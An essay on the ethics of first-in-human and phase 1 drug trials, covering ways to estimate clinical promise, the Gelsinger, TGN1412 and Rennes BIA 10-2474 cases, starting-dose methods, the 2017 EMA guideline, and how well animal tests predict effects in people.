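Clinical promise is the probability, judged from all earlier evidence, that a treatment will prove useful to patients. In *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*, Kimmelman and London (2011) argue that boards, sponsors and investigators estimate it badly because they give too little attention to flaws in the animal studies and look at too narrow a range of evidence.

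They sort the flaws by the question that a reviewer should ask:

- **Internal validity:** did the drug cause the improvement in the animals? In one review, researchers had assigned animals to groups at random in only 12% of studies, and had hidden the groups from whoever measured the results in only 14%.
- **Construct validity:** does the experiment resemble the treatment that doctors plan to give? AstraZeneca tested its failed stroke drug NXY-059 in rodents with normal blood pressure, while most people who have strokes have high blood pressure.
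- **External validity:** does the effect hold when conditions change? Of ten brain-protecting drugs in later trials, researchers had tested only two in both rodents and higher species.

A board can check these points for a single drug by reading the studies, but how well animal tests predict human results in general is a larger question.

Boards look only at studies of the drug in front of them, a habit Kimmelman and London call "evidential conservatism". But almost every drug that gets that far has encouraging animal results, and a board can often learn more from what happened to similar drugs, known as the reference class. Eli Lilly designed semagacestat to reduce the body's production of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In a large trial, patients who took it did worse than those on a placebo and had more skin cancer. Eight other drugs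 aimed at amyloid had already failed in randomised trials or proved too toxic. Kimmelman and London think this record should have tempered confidence in semagacestat, however good its own animal results looked.

Choosing the class is the hard part, because any drug belongs to many groups. Kimmelman and London give the example of a stroke drug, which could be grouped with other stroke drugs or with "drugs beginning with the letter 'n'". They suggest grouping drugs by the causal claim behind them, such as "lowering amyloid slows dementia". Their own class of eight was still a mixture that included a vaccine, a cholesterol drug and the diabetes drug Avandia.

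Later results were mixed. In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid from the brain and slowed patients' decline by about a quarter in its main trial. Other drugs that, like semagacestat, block the enzymes that make amyloid also failed. A board that used the broad class would have been right about semagacestat but too pessimistic about lecanemab. Kimmelman and London allowed that some variant might eventually succeed and asked only for lower confidence.

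Two later papers turned these ideas into a procedure. Kimmelman and Henderson (2016), in *Assessing risk/benefit for trials using preclinical evidence*, have reviewers gather all the relevant animal studies, measure the size of the effects and discount them for threats to validity. Reviewers then adjust the result according to how drugs in the same class, with similar evidence behind them, fared in people. Kimmelman and Federico (2017), in *Consider drug efficacy before first-in-human trials*, ask three questions:

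1. How likely is the drug to prove useful, judging by others in its class or for the same disease?
2. If it does work in people, how likely were these animal results?
3. If it doesn't, how likely were they?

These are the ingredients of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If the answer to the first question is written as odds, then

new odds = old odds × (answer 2 ÷ answer 3).

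### The sixth drug in a class

A hypothetical drug for nerve pain blocks an enzyme that five earlier drugs also blocked. All five relieved pain in rats but failed in patients.

Suppose that before any of those trials, experts would have given a 40% chance that the enzyme matters in human nerve pain and, if it does, a one-in-four chance that any particular drug against it would succeed. The first drug then had the usual one-in-ten prospects (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1). If the enzyme matters, five drugs in a row would still all fail about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). If it doesn't matter, they were bound to fail. After five failures, the chance that the enzyme matters is

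(0.4 × 0.24) ÷ (0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6) = 14%.

The sixth drug's chance of success is a quarter of that, or about 3.4%.

The board then considers the animal results. The one-in-ten figure describes drugs that reached human trials, and nearly all of those had looked good in animals. The sixth drug's results therefore count further in its favor only if they would be unusual for a drug that was going to fail. The percentages below are also invented.

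| Animal evidence | Chance of seeing it if the drug works | Chance of seeing it if it doesn't | Clinical promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small study without blinding, in which an existing painkiller did better | 20% | 40% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary good results | 80% | 80% | 3.4% |
| Randomised, blinded and repeated by an independent laboratory | 60% | 15% | 12% |

Excellent animal work roughly makes up for five failures, while ordinary work leaves the drug at a third of the usual prospects.

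The board can still approve a trial with an estimate of 3.4%, but it should find out why the five drugs failed. If they blocked the enzyme completely and patients were still in pain, the sponsor needs a new reason to expect a different result. If they never reached the nerves in useful amounts, their failure is little evidence about the enzyme, and the estimate for a drug that does reach the nerves returns to nearly one in ten. The board could also ask the sponsor to measure how much of the enzyme the drug blocks in the volunteers, so that even a failure could spare others from testing a seventh or eighth drug. Kimmelman and London suggest similar responses to a poor forecast, such as more laboratory work, a safer design, or going ahead solely for the value of the knowledge.

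In January 2016 a healthy man died in France after taking an experimental drug from the Portuguese company Bial, and four other volunteers suffered serious neurological damage. According to experts quoted in the press, at least five drugs designed to act in a similar way had already failed in people. Kimmelman and Federico report that fewer than two of the 63 pages in the investigator's brochure concerned evidence that the drug had the intended effect. Bial also had data showing that a drug already on sale relieved pain in animals better, but it left those data out of a summary figure. The company says that it followed all the norms for human testing and that nobody could have predicted the harm. The harm may have been unpredictable, but the evidence of benefit was visibly weak before the trial.

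### Whether this would block unusual ideas

Critics of these proposals worry that reviewers would stop promising drugs, especially unusual ones whose evidence looks weak at first. Kimmelman and Federico reply that they want reviewers to examine the evidence critically but don't insist that it be strong. For a disease with no good animal model, such as many brain diseases, weak evidence might be enough to justify testing a fairly harmless drug if patients badly need a treatment. Kimmelman and London add that they can't see how medicine advances by relying on dubious predictions.

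The reply is convincing for a new idea, which has no failed predecessors and so starts with the same prospects as any other drug. The method counts most against the sixth attempt at an old idea. This is usually right, but lecanemab was a late attempt at an old idea, and it slowed decline in Alzheimer's patients. The reply also depends on boards treating a low estimate as a reason to look more closely. A board that fears blame could easily use "3%" as a ground for refusal, and nobody would find out whether the treatment worked.

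The estimates are also rough. In The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, Kimmelman says a study by his group found that even experts had great difficulty telling which treatments would succeed. Reviewers would probably disagree about the second and third questions, which take much more judgement than counting earlier failures, and the percentages in the table could easily be off by half.

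Lavery (2011), in *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?*, thinks the proposal would encourage the right kind of question, but that the file may give a board no clue which question to ask. He cites TGN1412, an antibody that made six healthy men critically ill in London in 2006 at a small fraction of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Protection against unknown dangers depends mostly on how cautiously researchers give the first doses.

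### How dangerous these trials are

Serious harm to healthy volunteers is rare. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, summarises a 2015 study in *The BMJ* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, who examined 394 phase 1 studies of non-cancer drugs, run by Pfizer between 2004 and 2011 with 11,028 participants. There were 34 serious adverse events, such as a stay in hospital. The drugs caused 11 of them and the study procedures seven, together about one for every 600 participants. The other 16 were unrelated, and four of those happened to people taking a placebo. Nobody died or suffered lasting disability because of a drug.

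When none of *n* people die, statisticians put the highest plausible death rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. For 11,028 participants that is one in 3,700, so a death rate of one in 10,000 could easily have been missed. The figures also come from a single large company with its own testing centres, and many phase 1 studies test drugs that people have already taken. For first-in-human trials, Kimmelman and Federico cite the European Medicines Agency's count of two severe accidents in 3,100 trials between 2005 and early 2017. Such accidents are rare, but they can injure nearly everyone who takes the dose.

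A newer but smaller study had similar results. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* (Jung, Braun and Wensing, 2020) pooled 12 trials by the drug company Bayer, which employed all three researchers. None of the 370 men who took an active drug had a serious event that the investigators attributed to the drug. By the same rule, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 0.8%.

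A board that reviews one study at a time cannot measure the risk that builds up when people join several trials. The 11,028 participants counted in the Pfizer studies were 4,620 people, some of whom took part in more than one trial. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* warns that very little is known about this cumulative risk.

Cancer trials usually enrol patients, and both the risks and the chance of benefit are higher than in trials with healthy volunteers. *Early drug development in solid tumours* (Chihara, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analysed 465 phase 1 trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2019. Of 13,847 patients, 0.7% died from the treatment. Altogether 8% died during the trials, and the cancer itself was the main cause. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 12.2% of the patients whose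 response was assessed. This figure rose from 9.6% in the first six years to 18.0% in the last seven, while the death rate stayed the same.

Those response rates are weak evidence of how patients will respond in a first-in-human trial. More than two-thirds of the trials tested combinations, often including a drug already in use, and 15.8% of those patients responded, compared with 3.5% of patients who took a single drug. Chihara and colleagues also note that first-in-human trials are underrepresented. However, some company trials that choose patients by the genetics of their tumours have had striking results.

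A tumour that shrinks may grow back within months, so Zhang, Fergusson and Kimmelman (2020), in *Proportion of Patients in Phase I Oncology Trials Receiving Treatments*, used a stricter measure than shrinkage. They found that one in 83 patients got a treatment that regulators later approved for their kind of cancer, at the dose they had received. In The ASCO Post's *Participation in Early Trials May Provide Some Patients With Access to Cancer*, Kimmelman puts the figure for phase 2 at one in six, and guesses that it is about one in three for phase 3. The measure misses patients who benefited from a drug that never reached the market, but it is closer to what most people mean by getting an effective treatment.

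Results for children vary even more. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology* (2018) pooled 170 trials and found that 10.3% of children responded and 2.1% died from the drugs. *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients* (2025) reports responses in 25.2% of 242 courses of treatment. In both papers, blood cancers responded far more often than solid tumours, so an average over all cancers can mislead parents about their own child's chances.

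### Mistaking a trial for treatment

Patients who join a trial often believe that its doctors designed it around the patients' needs, which ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. Doctors can encourage this belief. In 2014 the American Society of Clinical Oncology, the main professional body for US cancer specialists, declared phase 1 trials a viable treatment option for patients with advanced cancer. Kimmelman responded, according to McGill University, that some patients benefit but the vast majority have side effects and no major benefit. He wants doctors to present most phase 1 trials as a chance to help science.

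Naoko Takebe, who worked on the Chihara analysis, thinks the old pessimism is out of date. Reynolds reports in *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials* that Takebe hopes the new figures will lead doctors to refer more patients. The two positions are compatible if doctors give each patient the figures for the trial they are being offered. A patient considering a combination of known drugs has a fair chance of a response, but one considering the lowest dose of an untried drug should be told that a benefit is unlikely.

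### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, a genetic disease in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and medicines kept it under control. In September 1999, when he was 18, doctors in a phase 1 gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania infused a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene into the artery that supplies his liver. The virus set off a severe immune reaction, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

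The trial had no realistic prospect of helping Jesse Gelsinger, so only the knowledge it might produce could justify the risk. He knew he could not expect to benefit and volunteered because the results might help others, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. The researchers gave six small groups increasing doses, up to 300 times the first. *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases* reports that a related virus had corrected the defect in mice, but that in people the trial's virus reached only about 1% of liver cells.

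The severe form of the disease often kills baby boys soon after birth. Such infants had much less to lose than an active teenager, and some reviewers thought enrolling them would be more defensible. Dresser explains that the investigators chose stable adults partly because they feared that desperate parents wouldn't grasp how unlikely the treatment was to save their child.

Adults were the better choice for the start of the trial. An infant can't volunteer to help science, and US rules for federally funded research allow more than a small risk to a child only if the child may benefit directly. The lowest doses offered almost no prospect of benefit. The argument for starting with infants also had merit, because a parent's desperation calls for better explanation and seems a poor reason to move the danger to someone with more to lose.

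Choosing participants isn't always as hard as it was with OTC deficiency, where the people who had least to lose and the people who could best understand the trial were in different groups. Dresser describes the first trial of an embryonic stem cell treatment, which was for people with spinal cord injuries. The company enrolled people who had just been injured, although they still had a 6 to 10% chance of some natural recovery and had had little time to come to terms with the injury. People injured years earlier would have been safer participants and better able to decide.

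The researchers chose adults because adults could make a clear decision about taking part, but they did not give Gelsinger all the facts he needed to make one. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had earlier developed a similar fatal form of liver damage. The consent form that Gelsinger signed did not mention them. The researchers said that the monkeys had received a much higher dose of an earlier version of the virus. That is a fair argument, but volunteers should have had the chance to weigh it. The FDA also found that the team had failed to promptly report liver reactions in earlier participants, and that Gelsinger's ammonia level was too high for the trial when he was treated. In 2005 the university paid more than $500,000 to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

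His father Paul had supported the research at first. *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust* (2025) quotes what he wrote two years after his son's death: "All research subjects really want is to be able to trust the system."

### Whether haste caused delay

In January 2000 the FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and Dresser writes that the outcry led to several years of questions and delay for the field. In 1995 two senior geneticists, Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky, had already urged the US National Institutes of Health to put more effort into laboratory work before trials in people, according to *Designing Preclinical Studies in Germline Gene Editing*. In 2023, Seker Yilmaz and Gissen's *Genetic Therapy Approaches for Ornithine Transcarbamylase Deficiency* still described gene therapy for Gelsinger's disease as under development. A trial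 that began in 2024 gives a newer gene treatment to baby boys with the severe form.

Skipping a precaution can delay research more than taking it would. Suppose a precaution delays every gene therapy by a month, and a death like Gelsinger's delays the whole field by three years. The precaution then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of such a death by more than 1 in 36, or about three percentage points. Reporting the earlier liver reactions and pausing to investigate them might have delayed Gelsinger's trial by a few months, but would not have delayed others.

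Gelsinger's death can't account for all of the lost time, though. The virus reached too few liver cells to be a useful treatment, so researchers would have needed a better one anyway. The trial wasn't especially rushed either. It had gone through years of review beforehand, including by an expert committee at the National Institutes of Health that examined gene therapy proposals one by one. The worst failures were in disclosure, and a longer review would have fixed them only if it had uncovered what the researchers left out.

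A second gene therapy disaster had a different outcome. French trials treated children born with a disease that leaves them with almost no working immune system and usually kills in infancy. The treatment worked for most of them but later caused leukaemia in several. According to *DNA as Therapeutics*, the FDA halted all American trials that used similar viruses in blood stem cells in January 2003, consulted its advisers in February and eased the ban in April. The children had needed the treatment, and doctors had reported the leukaemias openly while the trials were still under way.

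## Setting the first dose and protecting the first volunteers

A regulator or ethics board that has doubts about a drug can allow the trial on conditions, such as a smaller first dose, a wait between the first volunteer and the second, or a limit on how high the doses go. Such conditions usually delay a trial by days or weeks. Two accidents among healthy volunteers, in London in 2006 and in the French city of Rennes in 2016, shaped the European rules on these precautions. In London the first dose was far too high, while in Rennes the harm came six months after a tiny first dose, when one group took a much larger dose every day.

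### Starting from the dose that animals tolerate

The older way to choose a first dose starts from the NOAEL (no observed adverse effect level), the highest dose that caused no detected harm in an animal study. The FDA published a version of the method in 2005, which Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level*, breaks into five steps:

1. Find the NOAEL in each species.
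2. Convert it to a human equivalent dose. Small animals generally clear drugs faster for their weight than people do, so toxicologists scale by body surface area. A monkey's dose per kilogram shrinks to about 32% for a person, and a rat's to about 16%.
3. Use the figure from the species that best resembles people for this drug. If nobody knows which one that is, use the lowest figure.
4. Divide by a safety factor of at least 10.
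5. Adjust the result if the drug is likely to act on the body at a smaller dose.

The London drug, TGN1412, was an antibody from the German company TeGenero. It switched on T cells, which direct much of the immune response, by attaching to a receptor on their surface called CD28. The company hoped to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis with it. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, so the sum went

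50 × 0.32 = 16 mg/kg

16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 mg/kg.

TeGenero went further and divided by 160, which gave 0.1 mg/kg. This was one-sixteenth of the highest starting dose the guidance allowed and, per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of what the monkeys had tolerated. But according to Sims, who worked for AstraZeneca and sat on an industry task force on early trials, nobody had adjusted the dose for differences in how strongly the antibody acts in monkeys and in people.

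### Six men at Northwick Park

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first session of the TGN1412 trial at a private research unit inside Northwick Park Hospital. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. They were the lowest-dose group in a study meant for 32 people, according to Pharmafile's *Learning from Northwick Park* (2007).

Within 90 minutes all six men on the drug had headaches, nausea and falling blood pressure. Their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation. By the next morning they were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All six survived, though two needed intensive support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

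The British regulator found no contamination and found that the research unit had followed the protocol and given the correct dose, according to BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*. The protocol allowed staff to dose the whole group within two hours. If they had treated one man and waited until the next day, one person would have fallen ill instead of six.

The monkey tests missed the danger because monkeys and people differ in one type of T cell. In people, effector memory cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has met before, carry CD28. In monkeys and the other species that companies use for safety tests, the helper cells of this type lack CD28, so the antibody could not attach to them. Monkeys had seemed a good model because they have a very similar form of CD28 on other cells. Laboratory tests on human blood cells had missed the danger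 too. British government scientists later reproduced the reaction, but only after they fixed the antibody to a surface instead of letting it float freely.

### Starting from the smallest dose that does anything

The British government asked a panel of experts under Gordon Duff to recommend changes. The panel concluded in its final report that the animal studies had not predicted a safe dose for people, and proposed the MABEL (minimal anticipated biological effect level) as a better starting point, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006). The MABEL is the lowest dose that should have any effect in people. Researchers estimate it from human cells and from how tightly the drug binds to its target, so it doesn't depend on animals reacting as people would.

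Sims worked it out for TGN1412 in two ways. One starts from human T cells in a dish. The mouse antibody from which TeGenero had developed TGN1412 made them multiply at a concentration of 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. An adult has about 2,500 millilitres of plasma, the liquid part of blood, so the dose that produces this concentration is

0.1 × 2,500 = 250 micrograms, or 0.25 mg.

For a 70 kg man that is a little over 0.003 mg/kg.

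The other calculation asks how many CD28 receptors the antibody would occupy. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg for a 70 kg man. Dissolved in his plasma, it gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar, a unit that counts molecules per litre. There are far fewer receptors than that, about 0.95 nanomolar, so most of the antibody stays free. Half the receptors are full when the free antibody reaches 1.88 nanomolar, a measure of how tightly it binds. The share of receptors it fills is therefore

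free antibody ÷ (free antibody + 1.88) = 17.8 ÷ 19.7, or about 90%.

The men's first dose switched on nearly every CD28 receptor the drug could reach in their blood. Sims suggests that, for a drug that activates the immune system, a suitable first dose would have switched on less than 10% of them, which means about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received.

The 10% figure is a judgement. For a drug that only blocks a receptor, occupying 90% of the receptors on the first day may be reasonable, and Sims warns that there is no simple algorithm. The cell calculation relied on a related antibody, and nobody knew how its strength compared with that of TGN1412. Still, researchers had published that antibody's effect on human cells in 2003, so TeGenero could have done the calculation before the trial. The MABEL also depends on the laboratory test used to derive it. A company that relied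 on the free-floating version of the test would have concluded that TGN1412 did very little at any dose.

A low starting dose only postpones the risk, because doses must eventually reach the level at which the drug works, but it gives doctors a chance to see a mild reaction before a severe one. The best evidence that this chance is worth having comes from TGN1412. A Russian company later resumed trials of the antibody in healthy volunteers at between 0.1% and 7% of the London dose, and the surge of cytokines did not recur.

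### Ten daily doses in Rennes

The drug that killed a volunteer in France, BIA 10-2474, blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Its maker, Bial, hoped it would relieve nerve pain and hired the French company Biotrial to run the trial. The fullest account is the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) from ANSM, the French medicines agency. ANSM had authorised the trial, and the experts it appointed had no remit to judge that decision, but they assessed the science in detail.

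Bial calculated its starting dose from the NOAEL, the highest dose at which animals showed no adverse effects. The most sensitive species was the rat, which tolerated 10 mg/kg a day for three months. The human equivalent is 1.6 mg/kg, or 96 mg for a 60 kg person. The first volunteers took 0.25 mg, about one four-hundredth of that amount, which the committee called careful. Between July and October 2015, eight groups took single doses that rose to 100 mg. In each group, one person took the drug and one took a placebo before the other six were dosed. Nobody suffered serious harm.

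Biotrial then tested a course of ten daily doses. Each group had eight people, two of them on placebo, and this time everyone in a group was dosed at once. Since 2006, France had advised sponsors to limit simultaneous dosing unless they could justify it.

| Group | Daily dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 mg | No serious effects |
| 2 | 5 mg | No serious effects |
| 3 | 10 mg | Two people had brief blurred vision |
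| 4 | 20 mg | No serious effects |
| 5 | 50 mg | One death, four others with symptoms |
| 6 | 100 mg | Never started |

The fifth group began on 6 January 2016. On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, one man went into hospital seriously ill. Biotrial did not think the drug could be the cause. At eight the next morning, before the results of his brain scan were in, its staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The trial stopped later that day. The first man was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began, and he died on 17 January. The other five also went into hospital, and four of them had symptoms. Two recovered without apparent lasting damage, and the other two still had trouble with coordination and memory when they left.

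The committee blamed the molecule, most probably because it bound to something in the brain other than its target, the enzyme FAAH. Pfizer's FAAH drug was about 14,000 times more selective for FAAH than for related enzymes, whereas Bial's was at most 100 times more selective. In the volunteers, a dose of 5 mg blocked FAAH almost completely, which was about a tenth of the dose Bial had expected to need from its animal studies. The extra drug at 50 mg a day therefore could not relieve any more pain, but it could bind to other things. It was also building up, and in some volunteers the level in the blood was still rising on the fifth and sixth days.

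Biotrial had, or could have had, much of this information before the fifth group started. But nobody lowered the planned doses when the human results showed that the drug was much stronger in people. The step from 20 to 50 mg was the steepest in the series, at a point where the committee thought the steps should have been getting smaller. Because blood tests take time, those who set the 50 mg dose had blood-level data only up to the 10 mg group.

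It is less clear whether the animal studies should have warned researchers. Several monkeys became so ill that researchers had to put them down, but their doses were equivalent to 40 to 100 times what the volunteers took. Three rodents had brain damage at very high doses, which the committee thought fairly common in such studies. A later review, *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, points out that animals were unsteady and weak even below the toxic doses. The committee warned that anyone who searches a large file after an accident will probably find something that matches it. Earlier drugs of this type had not harmed people in this way, which was falsely reassuring. The FDA reviewed the class and concluded that the toxicity was unique to Bial's drug, according to CenterWatch's *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474 do not pose*.

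### Who was at fault

France's social affairs inspectorate examined how Biotrial had run the trial (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016, *Enquete sur des incidents graves*). It began work at the minister's request while the volunteers were still in hospital. Its interim findings, as reported by Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, were that Biotrial had followed the regulations but made three major mistakes in handling the crisis. Biotrial did not keep itself properly informed about the first man's condition before dosing the others. It did not tell the other volunteers what had happened, so, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's account of the final report, they could not reconsider their consent. It was also late in telling the authorities.

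Biotrial disputed the charge of late reporting and denied responsibility for the accident, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The government told the Assemblée nationale that the inspectors did not think the mistakes justified suspending Biotrial's licence to run trials.

The failure to tell the volunteers seems to me the hardest to excuse.

It would have taken a few minutes, and any of the five could then have declined the sixth dose, whatever the doctors believed about the cause.

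The committee's first recommendation concerned the decision to run the trial at all. Its chair, Bernard Bégaud, told the news agency AFP that a trial should at least ensure the drug "has the chance of serving some purpose" (Medical Xpress, 2016). In a standard test on mice, the highest dose of BIA 10-2474 reduced signs of pain by 41%, compared with 76% for gabapentin, an existing painkiller that Bial had left out of its summary figure.

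The weak evidence of benefit did not itself harm the volunteers, but it made the trial more dangerous as well as more pointless. Bial had tested too narrow a range of doses to establish how much of the drug was enough, and a sponsor that doesn't know the effective dose can't tell when it is giving volunteers ten times that amount.

Bial welcomed the report and correctly noted that it had found no breach of the rules. The committee agreed that the animal file contained nothing that should have barred the drug from human testing. It also agreed that the drug did not count as high-risk under the European guideline of 2007, so Bial was entitled to use the NOAEL instead of the MABEL. The committee criticized the rules themselves and the people who followed them without asking whether the next dose made sense.

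### The rules that followed

After London, Duff's panel advised researchers testing new and potentially riskier drugs to give the first dose to one person and wait, CORDIS reported at the time. The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007. After Rennes, it wrote a broader one, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which took effect in February 2018. It covers all new chemical and biological drugs, whether or not they are considered high-risk. It excludes gene and cell therapies, although some of its principles may apply to them.

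| Precaution | 2017 guideline | London or Rennes |
|---|---|---|
| First dose in healthy volunteers | Below the dose likely to have a pharmacological effect | London: enough to fill about 90% of receptors |
| Sentinel dosing | One person on the drug, and one on placebo if the trial uses it, go first in every group | London: whole group within two hours. Rennes: whole group at once for repeated doses |
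| Dose ceiling | Normally within the range that acts on the target | Rennes: planned maximum 20 times the dose that almost fully blocked the enzyme |
| Review between groups | Results from the group just before, including the highest individual blood levels | Rennes: average blood levels from two groups back |
| Stopping rule | One serious reaction that the drug may have caused | Rennes: severe intolerance in four of the eight volunteers |

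The old stopping rule in Rennes was even laxer than it looks, because two of the eight volunteers were taking a placebo and four of the six on the drug would have had to become severely ill to trigger it. Under the 2017 guideline, one severely ill volunteer on the drug is enough, and the sponsor should inform participants of a serious safety problem before their next dose.

The rule still has a loophole because it applies only if someone judges that the drug may be responsible. Biotrial's doctors initially thought it wasn't. The rule would protect volunteers better if doctors treated any unexplained serious illness as a possible reaction until they had evidence of another cause.

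The protection from sentinel dosing (giving a treatment to one person and waiting before anyone else receives it) also depends on the length of the wait. A day would have been ample in London, where the reaction appeared within 90 minutes. In Rennes the first man fell ill on the fifth day, so a one-day wait would have changed little, since the others would already have been on their fourth dose. The wait there would have needed to be about a week. The guideline leaves the interval to the sponsor, who must base it on how the drug behaves in the body and how much remains unknown.

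### What the precautions cost in time

For single doses, a one-day wait in each of eight groups adds only eight days to a process that takes about ten years.

Sentinels delay a trial more when volunteers take repeated doses. If a sentinel finished the whole ten-day course before the rest of the group began, a trial with six groups like the one in Rennes would take 60 days longer. In the earlier example of an untested drug that might save 3,000 people a year, each week of delay led to about six more deaths on average, so 60 days would lead to about 50. That is a lot of deaths to accept for a precaution in every group, including those on doses that probably do nothing. The delay is easier to justify for the last few groups, where the guideline suggests sentinels are most useful: on the steep part of the dose-response curve, near full blockade of the target, or when blood levels start rising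 faster than the dose.

A dose ceiling can make up for the time that sentinel dosing adds. If Biotrial had stopped at 10 mg, twice the dose that almost fully blocked the enzyme, it would have needed three repeated-dose groups instead of six. Even if a sentinel in each group had finished the full ten days of dosing before the others began, the trial would have taken no longer than planned, and it would not have reached 50 mg.

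Sponsors have a reason to test doses above the active range. Some patients will clear the drug slowly because of kidney disease or another medicine, and it is useful to know how higher levels of the drug might affect them before thousands of people take it. The guideline therefore lets sponsors do this in healthy volunteers if they can justify it scientifically and proceed carefully. A 100 mg dose of Bial's drug would have been hard to justify, because the drug was so unselective and already blocked its target at 5 mg.

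### Patients for whom the first dose is too low

Very low starting doses suit healthy volunteers, who lose nothing if the drug has no effect. Cancer patients in a phase 1 trial may have only months to live, and a dose too small to work uses up some of that time. Duff's panel suggested that drugs acting on the immune system might be better tested first in patients than in healthy people, which added to this difficulty.

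Suppose the useful dose of a cancer drug is 100 times the starting dose. If doctors treat three patients at each dose and double the dose each time, they will treat seven groups, or 21 patients, before they reach it. Those 21 people face the drug's unknown risks, along with biopsies and hospital visits, with almost no chance of benefit.

One option is to start patients at a higher dose. For conventional chemotherapy, researchers often begin at a tenth of the dose that severely harms one in ten rodents, which is far above a MABEL. Under the EMA guideline, a first dose well below the expected active one may be inappropriate for some patients, and for advanced cancer the highest dose tested in animals need not be the limit. Starting higher is reasonable for drugs whose side effects doctors know how to recognise and treat. It is much less reasonable for a drug like TGN1412, because a patient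 weakened by leukaemia would have been less likely than a healthy man to survive the reaction it caused in the London trial.

For those drugs, doctors can still start low but raise the dose faster. In the same example, if they treat one patient at a time and triple the dose each time they see no effect, only five patients take less than the useful dose. At the first sign of an effect, they can switch to groups of three and smaller increases. Doctors can also let a patient who tolerated a low dose move up to a higher one, although this makes it harder to tell which dose caused a late side effect.

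Some patients will still be the first to receive a treatment, at a dose that probably won't help them. The guideline requires the sponsor to explain its choice of starting dose and inform the people who will take it.

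## How well animal tests predict what happens in people

Sponsors work out most first doses from animal studies, and animal results are often an ethics board's main evidence on whether a new drug might help anyone. How far the board can trust them depends on which of three questions it is asking: whether animals show the harms that people will later suffer, whether a drug that left animals unharmed is safe at the first human dose, or whether a drug that helps sick animals will help patients. People who argue about animal testing often use evidence on one question to answer another. In particular, they treat the high failure rate of new drugs as proof that animals can't detect the toxic ones, though most of these failures happen because the drugs don't work.

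### What a safety result is worth

Sensitivity is the share of harmful drugs that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless drugs that it clears. Both matter, because a test that flagged every drug would have perfect sensitivity but couldn't distinguish harmful drugs from harmless ones. To interpret a test result, a board needs the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a flagged drug is harmful, and the negative predictive value, which is the chance that a cleared drug is harmless.

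The early benchmark is a survey that Olson and colleagues published in 2000. According to *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, a critique of animal testing, it covered 150 compounds from 12 drug companies and 221 toxic effects in people. Rodents and larger animals together had shown 71% of the human toxicities, compared with 63% for larger animals alone, such as dogs and monkeys, and 43% for rodents alone. Because the survey included only drugs that had harmed people, it measured sensitivity but not how often animals show toxic effects from drugs that people tolerate.

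Monticello, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, looked at both kinds of mistake. The team, drawn largely from drug companies, compared animal results for 182 molecules with the side effects seen in phase 1, one organ system at a time. Sensitivity was 48% and specificity 84%, while the positive predictive value was 43% and the negative 86%. These figures fit together only if people had side effects in about a fifth of the comparisons. That makes it possible to rebuild the results for 1,000 comparisons, each of one drug in one organ system:

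| | Side effects in people | None in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| No harm in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Before seeing any animal results, a board would put the chance of side effects in a given organ at 20%. Harm to that organ in animals raises the chance to 43% (96 of 224), and no harm lowers it to 13% (104 of 776). Monticello and colleagues emphasize the second result, because 86% of the organs that looked safe in animals had no side effects in people. But 80% of all the organs had none, so looking safe in animals raised an organ's chance of having no side effects by only about six percentage points.

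A board reviewing a drug that is riskier or safer than average can use likelihood ratios, which don't depend on how common side effects are. Finding harm in animals triples the odds of side effects in people, because animal tests flag 48% of harmful drugs and 16% of harmless ones (48 ÷ 16 = 3). A clean result divides the odds by about 1.6, because the tests clear 84% of harmless drugs and 52% of harmful ones (84 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.6).

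| Chance of side effects before the animal tests | After harm in animals | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 3% |
| 20% | 43% | 13% |
| 50% | 75% | 38% |

Bailey and Balls (2019), in *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, draw partly on these ratios to conclude that animal tests are not fit for their purpose. Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal experiments. Bailey and Balls point out that toxicologists usually want a ratio above 10 before they call a test diagnostic. Of the 36 ratios for worrying results in the industry's data, two reached that level, and none of those for clean results did. In their own analyses, which covered more than 3,000 drugs, a clean result raised a 70% chance that a drug was harmless to just 74%.

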